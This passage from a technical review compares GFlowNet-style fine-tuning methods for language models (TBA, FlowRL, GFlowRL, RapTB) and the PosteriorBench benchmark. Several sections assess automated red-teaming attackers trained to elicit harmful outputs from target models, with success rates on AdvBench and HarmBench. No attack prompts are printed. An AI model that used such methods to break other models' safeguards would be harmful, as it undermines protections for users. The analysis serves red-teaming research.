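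All these measures also rely on the classifier to identify successes. When Lee and colleagues used a hate-speech classifier as the reward against Llama 2, the attacker learned to write prompts that the model refused. The hate-speech classifier rated four such exchanges between 0.72 and 0.96, while the safety classifier Llama Guard rated them at 0.02 or less. Llama Guard makes mistakes too. The examples from *Active Attacks* include an ordinary medical question with a conventional answer, which was counted as harmful specialised advice. Kwon and colleagues reduce this concern somewhat by checking their results with a classifier that the attacker hadn't trained on. The success rate stayed at about 93%, and the number of clusters fell from 134 to 107.

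### Were the baselines tuned equally?

The gap between GFlowNets and reinforcement learning is probably less certain than it appears in the tables. Lee and colleagues list detailed settings for their own method but none for the reinforcement learning baselines. PPO with novelty ended at 0% against Gemma, while supervised fine-tuning alone reached 4%. This looks more like a failed training run than the best PPO can do.

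PPO with novelty did much better in the experiments of Yun and colleagues, where its attacks succeeded against untuned targets 82% of the time on average. Against Gemma 3 4B, 33.3% of its attacks failed, with a standard deviation of 47.1 points. Three runs would give these figures if every attack succeeded in two of them and none succeeded in the third. Those experiments used a larger attacker and different targets, but they suggest that PPO's problem was unreliable training as well as a lack of variety.

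REINFORCE's collapse is also hard to interpret. Its objective included a KL penalty, so its optimum should have kept some variety unless the penalty was weak, and Lee and colleagues don't report the penalty's weight for this baseline. They also didn't give REINFORCE a supervised stage. They tried that stage with PPO, which had found no successful prompts to imitate.

The Stable-GFlowNet comparison has a similar gap. Kwon and colleagues describe their GFlowNet baseline as trajectory balance with a replay buffer and don't mention the supervised stage. If they left that stage out, they compared their method with only the GFlowNet training from the earlier method, which Lee and colleagues had already found inadequate on its own.

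## Can it handle long sequences and large models?

GFlowNet-style training has worked on answers thousands of tokens long and on models with up to 235 billion parameters, but only after researchers modified the loss. One modification, dividing log-probabilities by text length, also changes the target distribution. On mathematics and code, the resulting models were more accurate on average than models trained with PPO or GRPO. The evidence that they find more varied correct solutions is weaker.

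### What length does to the loss

With the usual reward, the trajectory balance residual is

log Z + log π(y) − log π_ref(y) − r(y)/β

Both log-probabilities are sums with one term per token. If training has raised each token's log-probability by an average of 0.01, the two sums differ by 0.2 for a 20-token sentence and by 80 for an 8,000-token solution. If β is 1/15, the difference between a right answer (score 1) and a wrong one (score 0) adds only 15, so small changes in token probabilities can outweigh the score. The gradient grows even faster than the residual, because it is the residual multiplied by a sum of 8,000 token gradients.

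Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *FlowRL*, trained a model without correcting for length. After 10 updates, the model's answers averaged 1,827 tokens and the norm of the gradient (its overall size) reached 4.6 million. After 50 updates, the answers averaged 9 tokens.

Long texts also make it harder to learn which choices were good. The text is scored only at the end, and trajectory balance multiplies every token's gradient by the same number. If a solution goes wrong in its last line, training lowers the probability of the thousands of correct tokens before it, and only other solutions that share those tokens and end correctly can reverse this. Younsi and colleagues use subtrajectory balance over whole reasoning steps, which gives feedback on smaller parts of the text.

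The partition function is a further difficulty, because it depends on how hard each problem is. If the reference model solves a problem with probability p and the score is 1 or 0, then

Z = 1 − p + p·exp(1/β)

With β = 1/15, log Z is 14.9 for a problem that the reference model solves 90% of the time, 8.1 for one it solves once in 1,000 attempts, and nearly 0 for one it almost never solves. A network that predicts log Z from the prompt therefore has to predict the reference model's success rate. Estimating log Z from samples avoids this, but eight attempts at the once-in-1,000 problem will usually all be wrong. When they are, and the policy still equals the reference model, the estimate and all eight residuals are 0, so the model learns nothing from that problem.

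### Writing and training on separate machines

Generating a long answer takes much more time than training on it. A model generates tokens one at a time, but it can compute the probabilities of all the tokens in a finished answer in one parallel pass. Hugging Face's *Keep the Tokens Flowing*, a survey of training software, notes that generating one batch of long answers can take hours on a single GPU while the GPUs reserved for training sit idle.

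Bartoldson, Venkatraman and colleagues (2025), in *Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony* (TBA), run both jobs at the same time:

1. Several "searcher" machines, each with a slightly outdated copy of the policy, write answers and score them.
2. One "trainer" machine draws answers from a shared replay buffer and updates the policy with trajectory balance.
3. Every k updates, the searchers add their new answers to the buffer and receive the latest policy.

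For each prompt, the trainer has probability m of using only the newest batch of answers, which are at most 2k − 1 updates old. Otherwise, it draws from the whole buffer, either favouring high-scoring answers or choosing high- and low-scoring answers equally often. The trajectory balance gradient is noisy with few samples, so the trainer estimates log Z from 20 answers per prompt, while comparable methods use about four.

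On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the 1-billion-parameter starting model solved 40.3% of the problems. After training with TBA, it solved an average of 54.6% across three runs, each of which took 82 minutes on four GPUs. An asynchronous version of DPO that trains on newly generated answers took about 1.5 times as long and scored 1.8 points lower. VinePPO, a variant of PPO, reached similar accuracy but took an estimated 50 times as long, based on its published time per update. VinePPO is unusually slow because it generates many extra continuations to judge partial solutions, so the factor of 1.5 is a better guide to TBA's speed advantage.

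The second task was summarising Reddit posts, with a learned model of human preferences providing the score. With a 410-million-parameter policy, TBA's summaries won 86% of comparisons, the same as PPO's and one percentage point more than DPO's. TBA's advantage was mostly speed. It trained about five times as fast as asynchronous DPO, or 3.8 times as fast with a 2.8-billion-parameter policy.

These runs relied heavily on recent samples. In the mathematics experiment, m was 0.95 and k was 2, so 95% of the draws came from answers no more than three updates old. Lower values of m reduced accuracy. For summaries, the win rate was 82% with m = 0.5 and 67% with m = 0.4. Trajectory balance has the same exact solution however old the texts are, but stale data still slowed or harmed learning.

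The mathematics runs also lowered β to 0.004, which gives a right answer e²⁵⁰ times the weight of a wrong one. Values around 0.003 made training unstable. A policy that matched this target would almost never write a wrong answer, so any variety would be among right answers. The researchers tested accuracy by always choosing the most likely token, so this test can't show whether that variety exists.

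In red-teaming, they compared TBA with Lee and colleagues' single-machine GFlowNet, without its supervised stage. The last column shows the average embedding distance between attack prompts.

| Attacker | Method | GPUs | Hours | GPU-hours | Successful attacks (%) | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | GFlowNet | 1 | 11.9 | 12 | 96.6 | 0.65 |
| GPT-2 | TBA | 4 | 1.7 | 7 | 94.5 | 0.42 |
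| GPT-2 | TBA | 64 | 2.9 | 186 | 97.6 | 0.49 |
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | GFlowNet | 1 | 37.4 | 37 | 100 | 0.32 |
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | TBA | 8 | 5.7 | 46 | 98.1 | 0.35 |

The reported speedup of about seven times came from using more GPUs. With the Llama attacker, TBA used more total GPU time than the one-machine method. With GPT-2, its attacks were clearly less varied, although adding searchers recovered some of the variety. TBA is useful to a developer who has many GPUs and little time, but this experiment doesn't show that it finds more varied attacks with the same amount of computation.

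These experiments also don't test long texts. The mathematics answers were limited to 512 tokens and the summaries to 128. Bartoldson and colleagues extended the work to a 7-billion-parameter model in the conference version.

### FlowRL: long reasoning with a learned Z

Zhu and colleagues allowed answers of up to 8,192 tokens. For each answer, their loss is

L = w · (c + (1/|y|)·log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] − r̂(y)/β)²

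where |y| is the number of tokens and c takes the place of log Z. A small three-layer network computes c from the language model's average internal representation of the prompt. The best β in their tests was 1/15.

The standardised score r̂, which comes from GRPO, is an answer's score minus the average score of eight answers to the same prompt, divided by the standard deviation of those eight scores. If one answer in eight is right, it gets 2.65 and the others get −0.38. If four are right, they get 1 and the others get −1. The reward for a given text therefore changes as the policy improves, so the training target changes too. When all eight answers are right, they all get 0, and the loss pulls the policy back towards the reference model (unless the software skips such groups).

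The weight w is π(y)/π_old(y), where π_old is the slightly older policy that generated the answer. Training clips w to a narrow range around 1 and treats it as a constant. The trajectory balance loss has the same solution without the weight, and only its equivalence with the KL divergence requires fresh samples. Zhu and colleagues added the weight because they regard trajectory balance as a method for fresh samples.

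Removing the weight still lowered average accuracy on six mathematics tests from 35.6% to 26.7%. Such a large drop is surprising, because clipping limits the ratio so tightly. If each of 1,000 tokens has become 0.1% more likely, the ratio is 2.7, but PPO's usual limits would cap the weight at 1.2. The drop may reflect unstable training more than the value of correcting for old samples.

The table shows accuracy in percent for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model, averaged over 16 attempts per problem. AIME and AMC are American mathematics competitions.

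| Test | Before training | PPO | GRPO | FlowRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 4.6 | 26.9 | 23.1 | 24.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 2.1 | 20.4 | 14.6 | 21.9 |
| AMC 2023 | 28.6 | 76.4 | 76.9 | 73.8 |
| MATH-500 | 52.5 | 69.2 | 61.6 | 80.8 |
| Minerva | 27.0 | 28.8 | 19.0 | 38.2 |
| Olympiad | 21.4 | 37.9 | 34.9 | 51.8 |
| Average | 22.7 | 43.3 | 38.3 | 48.4 |

FlowRL's average is 5.1 points higher than PPO's and 10 points higher than GRPO's. The advantage comes mainly from the last three tests, but PPO did better on AIME 2024 and AMC. With a 7-billion-parameter model, FlowRL averaged 35.6%, GRPO 32.5% and PPO 32.0%, but FlowRL was 10 points behind GRPO on AMC.

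Training with GRPO lowered accuracy on Minerva from 27% to 19%, which raises doubts about the baselines because Minerva's problems are similar to the training problems. Perhaps the model stopped writing answers in a form that the checker accepted, or the settings were a poor fit for GRPO. In either case, part of FlowRL's lead could come from avoiding that failure rather than from matching a distribution.

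The choice of β also mattered, since FlowRL beat GRPO only with a sharper target than β = 1/5 gives. At β = 1/5, the 7-billion-parameter model averaged 31.3%, which is lower than GRPO's average.

### What dividing by length does to the target

Dividing by length changes FlowRL's target as described earlier for GFlowRL. When the residual is zero, an answer's log-probability differs from its reference value by |y|·(r̂(y)/β − c). If all answers have length L, the score has L times its usual weight, as Liu and colleagues point out in their analysis of the same formula. The effective reward temperature is then β/L, which is 1/15,000 for 1,000-token answers and β = 1/15. At that temperature, a perfectly trained policy would practically never write a wrong answer.

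The fraction 1/15 is therefore misleading about how flat the target is. FlowRL's target gives up little accuracy for variety. It is close to the reference model's distribution over correct answers, so a correct solution that the reference model rarely writes stays rare compared with other correct solutions of the same length.

We can also work out how strongly the target favours long answers among the correct ones. Wrong answers get almost no probability, so for the total to be 1, correct answers must become 1/p times as likely on average, where p is the reference model's success rate. Each token multiplies an answer's probability by the same factor, so longer answers gain more.

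Suppose half of the reference model's correct answers are 500 tokens long and half are 2,000. If p is 20%, the correct answers must become five times as likely on average, with the short ones becoming 1.7 times as likely and the long ones 8.3 times.

| Reference model's success rate | Share of long answers among its correct ones | Share of long answers in the target |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50% | 53% |
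| 20% | 50% | 83% |
| 1% | 50% | 98% |

The preference for length is therefore weak on easy problems and strong on hard ones. Even small differences in length within a group of answers can add up over many updates. In Zhu and colleagues' training runs, FlowRL's answers grew to about 2,000 tokens after 100 updates, and GRPO's to about 1,200. This is consistent with the calculation but doesn't prove that the target caused the growth.

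If longer reasoning helps a model solve hard problems, some of FlowRL's accuracy may come from this preference for longer answers. A comparison at equal answer length would test that. TBA doesn't divide by length, so it doesn't have this preference, but its answers were also much shorter.

### GFlowRL: estimating Z instead

Liu and colleagues argue that the network for Z is FlowRL's main weakness. It starts from random values and has a few hundred updates to learn how hard each prompt is, whereas the language model starts with billions of trained parameters and needs only small changes.

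To test whether the network learns anything useful, they replaced its output with random numbers drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1. The 7-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on mathematics was 36.2% with random numbers and 35.6% with the network. A partial explanation is that log Z acts as a baseline, so an error in it has no effect on the average gradient when the samples come from the current policy.

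Zhu and colleagues had reached the opposite conclusion. Accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 15.4% to 9.8% when they removed the network and to 7.5% when they replaced it with a constant. But accuracy also fell, to 10.5%, when they gave the network five layers instead of three, a change that should hardly matter. AIME has only 30 problems a year, so differences of this size may be largely due to chance. The experiment with random numbers is somewhat better evidence because it covered six tests, though it too seems to rest on a single run.

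The evidence on stability is stronger. In a public log of one FlowRL run, the gradient norm exceeded one million in 55 of 421 updates. It never exceeded 7 with GRPO or with the new method, GFlowRL.

GFlowRL keeps FlowRL's division by length and makes these changes:

- It estimates log Z from the group of answers to each prompt and treats the estimate as a constant.
- It caps the weight for old samples from above but lets it fall towards zero.
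- It clips the flow gap, which is the residual computed with the policy that wrote the answer, so that one unusual answer can't dominate an update.

Most of the improvement in accuracy seems to come from clipping. With the 7-billion-parameter model, the full method averaged 40.9% on the six mathematics tests. Without clipping it averaged 37.0%, only 1.4 points more than FlowRL, so replacing the network for Z accounts for little of the gain. The replacement did make training much more stable. Even without clipping, the average gradient norm was just 0.6, which supports the claim that the network caused the extreme gradients.

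Liu and colleagues' clipping formula does the reverse of what they say it does. They say it leaves more room for raising the probability of rare correct solutions than for lowering the probability of common answers. But a text that the policy writes too rarely has a negative flow gap, and the formula limits negative values more tightly. *Asymmetric REINFORCE for Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Arnal et al., 2025) found that updates on old samples work better when they emphasize positive rewards more than negative ones. That supports the stated aim but not the printed formula, and the software may differ from both.

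Liu and colleagues also report that the log-variance loss, which TBA uses, barely improved their starting model. On a fresh group of answers, this loss has the same gradient as trajectory balance with a constant group estimate of log Z, because the residuals in the group sum to zero, which cancels the gradient of the estimate. The poor result must therefore have another cause, probably the lack of length normalisation or clipping. This result doesn't contradict the success of TBA, whose answers were at most 512 tokens long.

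### Results up to 235 billion parameters

The larger GFlowRL experiments used mixture-of-experts models, which activate only some of their parameters for each token. Training these models is less stable because the software that generates answers and the software that trains on them may activate different parameters for the same text. Answers could be up to 32,000 tokens long. The table shows average accuracy in percent on the six mathematics tests.

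| Model | Before training | GRPO | GFlowRL | Lead over GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion parameters | 23.0 | 32.5 | 40.9 | 8.4 |
| Qwen 3, 30 billion (3 billion active) | 74.5 | 75.8 | 78.3 | 2.5 |
| Qwen 3, 235 billion (22 billion active) | 81.3 | 82.4 | 83.4 | 1.0 |

FlowRL did not converge on either mixture-of-experts model, while GFlowRL trained stably on both with the same settings. This is good evidence that GFlowNet-style training can run at a scale where an earlier version failed.

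GFlowRL's lead over GRPO is much smaller on the larger models. These models were already strong before training and had less room to improve, so the smaller lead doesn't show that the method becomes less useful with size. On the largest model, GFlowRL had only 30 updates because of limited computing power, while GRPO had 100. GFlowRL's one-point lead is more impressive given that it used fewer updates, but 30 updates are too few to show that training stays stable over a long run.

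The 14-billion-parameter GFlowRL model reached a rating of 2,048 on Codeforces, a competitive programming site, compared with 1,936 for DeepCoder, a model of the same size trained with an improved version of GRPO. With 7-billion-parameter models, GFlowRL led ordinary GRPO by 332 points. The smaller lead of 112 points over DeepCoder suggests that tuning GRPO well removes much of GFlowRL's advantage, although the two comparisons also differ in model size.

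Liu and colleagues also trained an attacker that converses with its target over several turns. Its attacks succeeded 82.5% of the time on the AdvBench test and 79.5% on HarmBench, compared with 80.1% and 75.0% for the best earlier attacker. FlowRL again produced no usable attacker. These figures don't measure how many kinds of attack the model found.

### More accurate, or more varied?

A model can improve its average accuracy by solving the same problems more reliably. Pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts, is more sensitive to variety. Zhu et al. and Liu et al. report both measures for 7-billion-parameter models on LiveCodeBench, a programming test. The counts in the last column assume the test has 279 problems, which is consistent with the reported pass@16 percentages.

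| Method | Average accuracy (%) | Pass@16 (%) | Problems solved at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30.7 | 49.5 | 138 |
| GRPO | 32.8 | 52.3 | 146 |
| PPO | 35.1 | 54.5 | 152 |
| FlowRL | 37.4 | 56.3 | 157 |
| GFlowRL | 38.6 | 58.1 | 162 |

Both GFlowNet-style methods did better on both measures. FlowRL beat PPO by 2.3 points in average accuracy and by 1.8 points (five problems) in pass@16. On this test, it solved somewhat more problems and was also more reliable on those it could solve. If its main advantage were trying more approaches, its lead should grow with the number of attempts, but it was slightly smaller in pass@16 than in average accuracy.

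To measure variety directly, Zhu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rate the diversity of 16 attempts at each AIME problem on a scale from 1 to 5. FlowRL scored 2.28, PPO 1.31 and GRPO 1.23. Human judges, who used a scale from 1 to 3, gave FlowRL 2.45, PPO 1.67 and GRPO 1.42. Using a different judge model, Liu and colleagues obtained 3.93 for GFlowRL, 2.64 for FlowRL and about 1.2 for both PPO and GRPO.

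The differences are large, and people and language models agree on which method produces the most varied answers. However, the ratings cover all attempts, including wrong ones. At both model sizes, more than three-quarters of FlowRL's answers to AIME problems were wrong, so much of the variety may be among wrong answers. FlowRL's answers are also longer, which gives a judge more text in which to find differences.

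Neither set of ratings includes the model before training, so we can't tell whether GFlowNet-style training made the solutions more varied or only preserved variety that PPO and GRPO removed. The calculation for length normalisation makes the second explanation more likely, since the target mostly keeps the reference model's proportions among correct answers of similar length.

GFlowRL's results are not an independent replication of FlowRL's. Xiaodong Liu and Jianfeng Gao of Microsoft co-wrote both papers, and the 7-billion-parameter results for PPO, GRPO and FlowRL are identical in both, so any weakness in those baselines affects both comparisons. Among other groups using related losses, Fawkes and Hartford trained models with up to 14 billion parameters, and Wang and colleagues trained models with up to 32 billion.

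The main baselines in both papers also do little to encourage variety. A developer who wants varied solutions could instead add an entropy bonus to GRPO or raise the scores of rare correct answers, as MARA does. Beating ordinary GRPO on a diversity score doesn't show that a GFlowNet loss is better than these simpler changes.

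## How close do trained models come to the target distribution?

A trained model can get high rewards and still be far from its target distribution. Xun and colleagues measured this distance directly with the PosteriorBench benchmark, which compares trained models with exact target samples. GFlowNet fine-tuning usually ended up farther from the target than plain supervised fine-tuning on samples obtained by rejection sampling. Wang and colleagues trace similar failures to the training losses and the replay buffer. Their fixes make the output much more varied, but their measurements don't establish how well it matches the target.

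### What a test has to measure

Suppose 1,000 answers share the highest reward and a model writes only 100 of them, each equally often. Every sample earns the highest reward, and two random samples differ 99% of the time, compared with 99.9% for a perfect sampler. Neither the average reward nor a typical diversity score would reveal the 900 missing answers.

This model's reverse KL divergence is log 10, or about 2.3, because it generates each of its answers ten times too often. Its forward KL divergence is infinite because the model never generates some answers that have positive probability under the target.

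Now suppose a model samples from the target distribution half the time and otherwise writes one particular answer that has a probability of one in a billion under the target. Its forward KL is only 0.7, because every other answer is half as likely as it should be, but its reverse KL is about 9.7. A test therefore needs to measure KL in both directions.

Reverse KL can be estimated from the model's own samples, but forward KL requires samples from the target distribution. Xun and colleagues point out that some earlier work estimated divergences from the model's samples alone, which can miss parts of the target distribution that the model rarely samples. Computing either divergence also requires the normalizing constant Z, which converts a text's reward into its target probability.

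### What a small loss guarantees

The training loss is much easier to measure than either divergence. The bound that Hu and colleagues prove in *Towards Understanding the Training of GFlowNets* connects the two. For text, the proof starts from

KL(π‖π*) + KL(π*‖π) = Σ (π(y) − π*(y)) · log[π(y)/π*(y)]

The logarithm is the trajectory balance residual minus the error in log Z. That error is the same for every text, and the differences π(y) − π*(y) add up to zero, so the error cancels. This leaves a sum of residuals, each weighted by π(y) − π*(y). The training loss instead weights them by how often each text appears in training, which is why the bound contains the coverage factor C. The bound also contains the square root of the loss, so halving the bound requires cutting the loss to a quarter.

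A large loss doesn't prove that the policy is far from the target distribution. If the policy matches the target exactly but the estimate of log Z is too low by 2.3, the squared residual is 5.3 for every text, even though both divergences are zero.

Hu and colleagues also ask how good the sampler is when the gradient is close to zero but the loss is not. They split the residuals into a part that small parameter changes can correct and a part that such changes can't. Only the first part affects the gradient.

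For example, suppose a model has to give tea and water the same probability, although their rewards are 3 and 1. If all three drinks appear equally often in training, the gradient is zero when coffee has a probability of 63% and tea and water have 18% each. The residuals for tea and water are then −0.55 and 0.55, and any change that shrinks one enlarges the other. A model with a separate adjustable number for each drink would not have this error.

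Let ε be a bound on the uncorrectable part. If coverage is good, the training distribution changes in a controlled way, and some technical conditions hold, the expected sum of the two divergences after T updates is of order ε + 1/√T. More training shrinks only the second term, so developers have a reason to care about model capacity as well as coverage. The theorem doesn't give the size of ε for a particular language model.

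### A benchmark with a billion responses

PosteriorBench chooses targets simple enough for exact sampling. The model has to reproduce the reference model's own responses, restricted to those that show a rare behaviour. Calling such a response a hit, the target is

π*(y) = π_ref(y)/Z for hits, and 0 for everything else

Xun and colleagues drew 50 million responses to each of 20 prompts from Qwen3.5-0.8B. A program labelled them for seven behaviours, including swearing, mentioning goblins and using an em dash. The responses that show a given behaviour are exact samples from the target for that behaviour, and their share of all responses gives an accurate estimate of Z, which here is the probability that the reference model shows the behaviour.

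The benchmark uses 21 combinations of prompt and behaviour, with the behaviour appearing in anywhere from about one in 100,000 responses to one in ten. For each combination, it holds back 250 hits (responses that show the behaviour) to measure forward KL and uses up to 128 hits from the trained model to measure reverse KL. Both measurements compare only hits with hits, and the benchmark separately checks that at least 10% of the model's responses are hits.

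A model that misses this threshold gets the scores of a dummy sampler that always writes the same response. To prevent infinite scores, the benchmark caps each response's contribution to forward KL at 50, so the dummy sampler's forward KL is about 50.

The GFlowNet runs use the subtrajectory balance loss and a buffer that replays the highest-reward responses. A hit's reward is its probability under the reference model, and a miss's reward is its own probability under that model times 10⁻⁸. A perfectly trained model would still produce hits more than 99.9% of the time on every task.

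Supervised fine-tuning trains on outputs that show the target behaviour, which are found by rejection sampling, and the benchmark includes the computation needed to find them. Xun and colleagues tuned both methods on two other combinations of prompt and behaviour.

### Realistic hits, but not enough of them

At larger budgets, every earlier training method had higher divergences in both directions than supervised fine-tuning with the same budget, except that the GFlowNet's reverse KL at its largest budget was lower by less than one standard error. The next table shows single runs at the largest budgets on five tasks, with the GFlowNet's result first in each pair.

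| Behaviour | Frequency in reference model | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Hit rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Em dash | 1 in 40 | 2.0 / 0.4 | 1.4 / 0.3 | 95 / 18 |
| Goblin | 1 in 9,000 | 7.8 / 2.3 | 4.2 / 3.0 | 96 / 19 |
| Swearing, question about slang | 1 in 18,000 | 9.1 / 3.1 | 2.8 / 4.3 | 88 / 18 |
| Mention of ChatGPT | 1 in 20,000 | 4.8 / 2.6 | 1.6 / 2.6 | 94 / 40 |
| Swearing, question about games | 1 in 56,000 | 7.8 / 6.7 | 2.7 / 6.6 | 65 / 16 |

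The GFlowNet had lower reverse KL on the three rarest behaviours but higher forward KL on all five. On those three, its hits were more typical of the target but covered less of it. A reward-ranked buffer could have this effect, because it ranks hits higher the more likely they are under the reference model.

A model's failure to cover part of the target matters if a developer wants to estimate how often a behaviour occurs. The standard method, importance sampling, weights each hit by its probability under the reference model divided by its probability under the trained one. Xun and colleagues estimate that the number of samples needed is about e^(forward KL) divided by the hit rate. For the slang question, that is about 10,000 samples from the GFlowNet and 120 from the supervised model. Someone who only wants a few realistic examples would reasonably prefer the GFlowNet, which produces almost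 five times as many hits per response.

The 10% threshold probably helps supervised fine-tuning. Its early checkpoints (saved copies of the model) stay close to the reference model, and they qualify for the benchmark once they produce enough hits. When Xun and colleagues lowered the threshold to 1%, the average forward KL for supervised fine-tuning at about 500,000 inferences fell from 10.0 to 4.6. Early GFlowNet checkpoints were eligible under the same rules, but those rules suit a method that improves gradually.

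### Failures on the rarest behaviours

With a budget of about 500,000 inferences, the earlier methods failed only on behaviours that occur in less than 1% of responses, and most of the failed runs were on behaviours rarer than one in 10,000. Generating a response, computing its probability and making one forward pass in training each count as one inference. A new GFlowNet sample uses two, one to generate the response and one to compute its reward, so the budget allows at most 250,000 samples. A model that had not yet improved would therefore find only two or three examples of a one-in-100,000 behaviour.

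Xun and colleagues attribute the failures to this shortage of hits, but the methods also seem to differ in how well they use the few hits they find. Supervised fine-tuning would find only about four hits under the same conditions, yet none of its runs failed at this budget.

The GFlowNet's buffer may be part of the problem. The factor of 10⁻⁸ lowers the log-reward of a response without the behaviour by 18.4. If such a response has a log-probability of −35 under the reference model, its log-reward is −53.4, so it still ranks above a response that shows the behaviour but has a log-probability of −60. A full buffer could then discard a rare response with the behaviour to keep a common one without it.

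### Choosing the wrong checkpoint

Hu, Jain and colleagues' original method for language models selects the checkpoint with the highest average log-reward. Xun and colleagues compared this rule with the benchmark's on 12 tasks, using the same saved checkpoints for both. They did the same for four other methods, including contrastive twist learning (CTL), which freezes the language model and trains a small network to adjust its token probabilities. Each pair in the table gives the result under the method's own rule, then under the benchmark's.

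| Method | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Failed runs out of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GFlowNet | 25.5 / 10.9 | 58.1 / 14.1 | 5 / 1 |
| CTL | 15.5 / 15.5 | 6.6 / 6.0 | 0 / 0 |
| GDC, final policy | 31.3 / 22.7 | 52.7 / 21.9 | 2 / 0 |
| KL-DPG | 50.0 / 35.1 | 126.2 / 66.2 | 11 / 4 |
| JS-DPG | 49.9 / 35.6 | 105.6 / 75.1 | 9 / 6 |

(KL-DPG and JS-DPG are versions of f-DPG that minimise different divergences.)

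Most of the GFlowNet's improvement in forward KL comes from avoiding failures. Each failure adds about 4.2 (50/12) to the average. Without the failed runs, the averages would be 8.0 under the GFlowNet's own rule and 7.4 under the benchmark's, but they would cover different tasks.

Average log-reward is a poor guide to how close a model is to the target distribution. In the three-drinks example, a model that always writes coffee gets log 6, or 1.79, while the correct sampler averages only 1.40 because it also writes tea and water. Adding entropy to average log-reward gives J, the objective from the comparison with reinforcement learning, and J is highest for the correct sampler.

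Comparing checkpoints by log-reward without accounting for entropy can also favour one that rarely produces hits. For example, a model that repeatedly generates the same bland miss, with a log-probability of −10, gets a log-reward of −28.4. A model that samples accurately from the target distribution, with varied hits that average −60, would score much lower.

The benchmark's rule estimates reverse KL instead. For checkpoints with enough hits, it ranks them by a smoothed version of

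log(hit rate) + average over hits of log[π_ref(y)/π(y)]

which estimates log Z − reverse KL. Developers can compute this without target samples or knowledge of Z. It doesn't measure forward KL, so it can still choose a model that covers only part of the target.

### How far the benchmark result extends

PosteriorBench tests a small model on responses of at most 50 tokens. Its labels are yes-or-no, so a GFlowNet gets no signal of progress until it first samples a response with the target behaviour. Xun and colleagues chose these labels because many real behaviours are either present or absent. The story and arithmetic tasks of Hu, Jain and colleagues used graded rewards, so the PosteriorBench result is better evidence about searching for rare behaviours than about infilling.

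Supervised fine-tuning also took about a million inferences to match methods that need no training, such as choosing a good system prompt. On two behaviours that require a language model as judge, with responses of up to 2,048 tokens, it performed worse than on the main benchmark and overfitted to one set of hits. Part of the increase in KL comes from the longer responses, because small errors in token probabilities add up. On larger models, Xun and colleagues tested only methods that need no training.

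The benchmark also tests one particular GFlowNet recipe. Wang and colleagues found problems with both of its main components, subtrajectory balance and reward-ranked replay.

### Why outputs share the same opening

Wang and colleagues call the loss of variety in early tokens "prefix collapse". When they trained the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 to complete molecules with trajectory balance, only 10.5% of the valid completions had at least seven tokens, and 41% of those began with the same seven tokens.

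To explain this, they split the trajectory balance residual at some point in the text:

residual = X − Y

X = log Z + log π(opening)

Y = log R(y) − log π(rest of the text | opening)

X depends only on the opening, while Y depends on which continuation the model sampled. For a fixed opening, the expected loss is (X − average of Y)² plus the variance of Y. Training should move X towards the average of Y, but each sample gives only one noisy value of Y.

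A few high-reward texts can dominate the updates. Training on each one raises the probability of its opening, so more samples share that opening and the buffer fills with similar texts. The model samples other openings less often, so it learns less about the rewards of texts that start with them.

An inaccurate log Z may also contribute. In the arithmetic runs where Wang and colleagues report the learned log Z, it ended between 0.036 and 0.063, whichever loss they used. With a learning rate of 10⁻⁴ and at most 5,000 updates, it may hardly have moved from its starting value. When log Z is wrong, trajectory balance partly trains the model to imitate its training texts, 70% of which come from the replay buffer under these settings. This could explain why the output is narrow when the buffer is narrow and broad when the buffer contains all the correct answers.

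### Why subtrajectory balance affects stopping

A model has length bias when its texts are systematically too short or too long. In the molecule task, where the limit was 10 tokens, training with trajectory balance produced texts averaging 3.1 tokens, while subtrajectory balance produced texts averaging 8.4.

Subtrajectory balance is prone to termination drift, in which training reduces many squared errors at once by changing when the model stops. Suppose two prefixes have equal task scores, and training has made the four tokens between them 16 times as likely as under the reference model. The residual is then log 16. Training can remove this residual by correcting the token probabilities or by making the model 16 times less likely to stop at the later prefix.

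In Expr24, the task of writing expressions that equal 24, the model trained with subtrajectory balance had an average log-probability of −79.6 for stopping where the text ended. That is a probability of about 10⁻³⁵, so the length limit must have ended the texts. Only 22.9% of the expressions were correct.

Wang and colleagues then kept only the segments that begin at the start of the text and added a learned Z. The average stopping log-probability rose to −0.07 and accuracy to 99.9%. This is good evidence that the segments starting in the middle cause the drift, although the experiment changed two things at once.

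Larger models also sometimes failed to stop. On molecules, models trained with subtrajectory balance produced valid output 31% of the time with 3 billion parameters, 39% with 8 billion and 80% with 32 billion. The hit rate in PosteriorBench wouldn't show this failure, because a response can contain the required word and still not stop.

### RapTB gives openings credit for what follows

Rooted absorbed prefix trajectory balance (RapTB) keeps the ordinary trajectory balance loss and adds feedback on prefixes. Let δ_k be the residual the text would have if it stopped after token k, and δ₀ the residual if it stopped before the first token. The method uses δ_k − δ₀, in which log Z cancels. Each difference covers a segment that begins at the start of the text, so a text of n tokens needs n segments instead of the roughly n²/2 that start at any token.

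A prefix often has no useful score of its own. RapTB therefore gives it some of the score from later in the same text. If u_k is the task score's contribution to the log-reward when the text stops after token k, the new target combines two quantities:

u_k^max = the largest of u_k, …, u_n

u_k^soft = (1/b) · log Σ_{j=k}^n exp(b·u_j − b·ρ·(j−k))

u_k^target = a·u_k^max + (1 − a)·u_k^soft

The setting b controls how strongly the second quantity favours the highest score, and ρ reduces the credit from distant tokens. The complete loss is

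L_RapTB = δ_n² + η · weighted average of (δ_k − δ₀ + u_k − u_k^target)²

where η sets the weight of the prefix feedback.

Take the expression 8 × 2 + 8 and suppose a correct answer adds 5 to the log-reward. The prefix "8 × 2" equals 16, so its own contribution is 0. With the Expr24 settings of b = 3, ρ = 0.5 and a = 0.8, u^max is 5 and u^soft is about 4. The prefix gets a target of 4.8, so training makes the opening more likely. (The code also applies a small discount for distance and skips very short prefixes.)

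RapTB treats the stopping probabilities as constants when computing the prefix feedback, so only the ordinary trajectory balance term can change them. This prevents the shortcut described above. Without this precaution, the average molecule length fell from 6.1 to 3.4 tokens.

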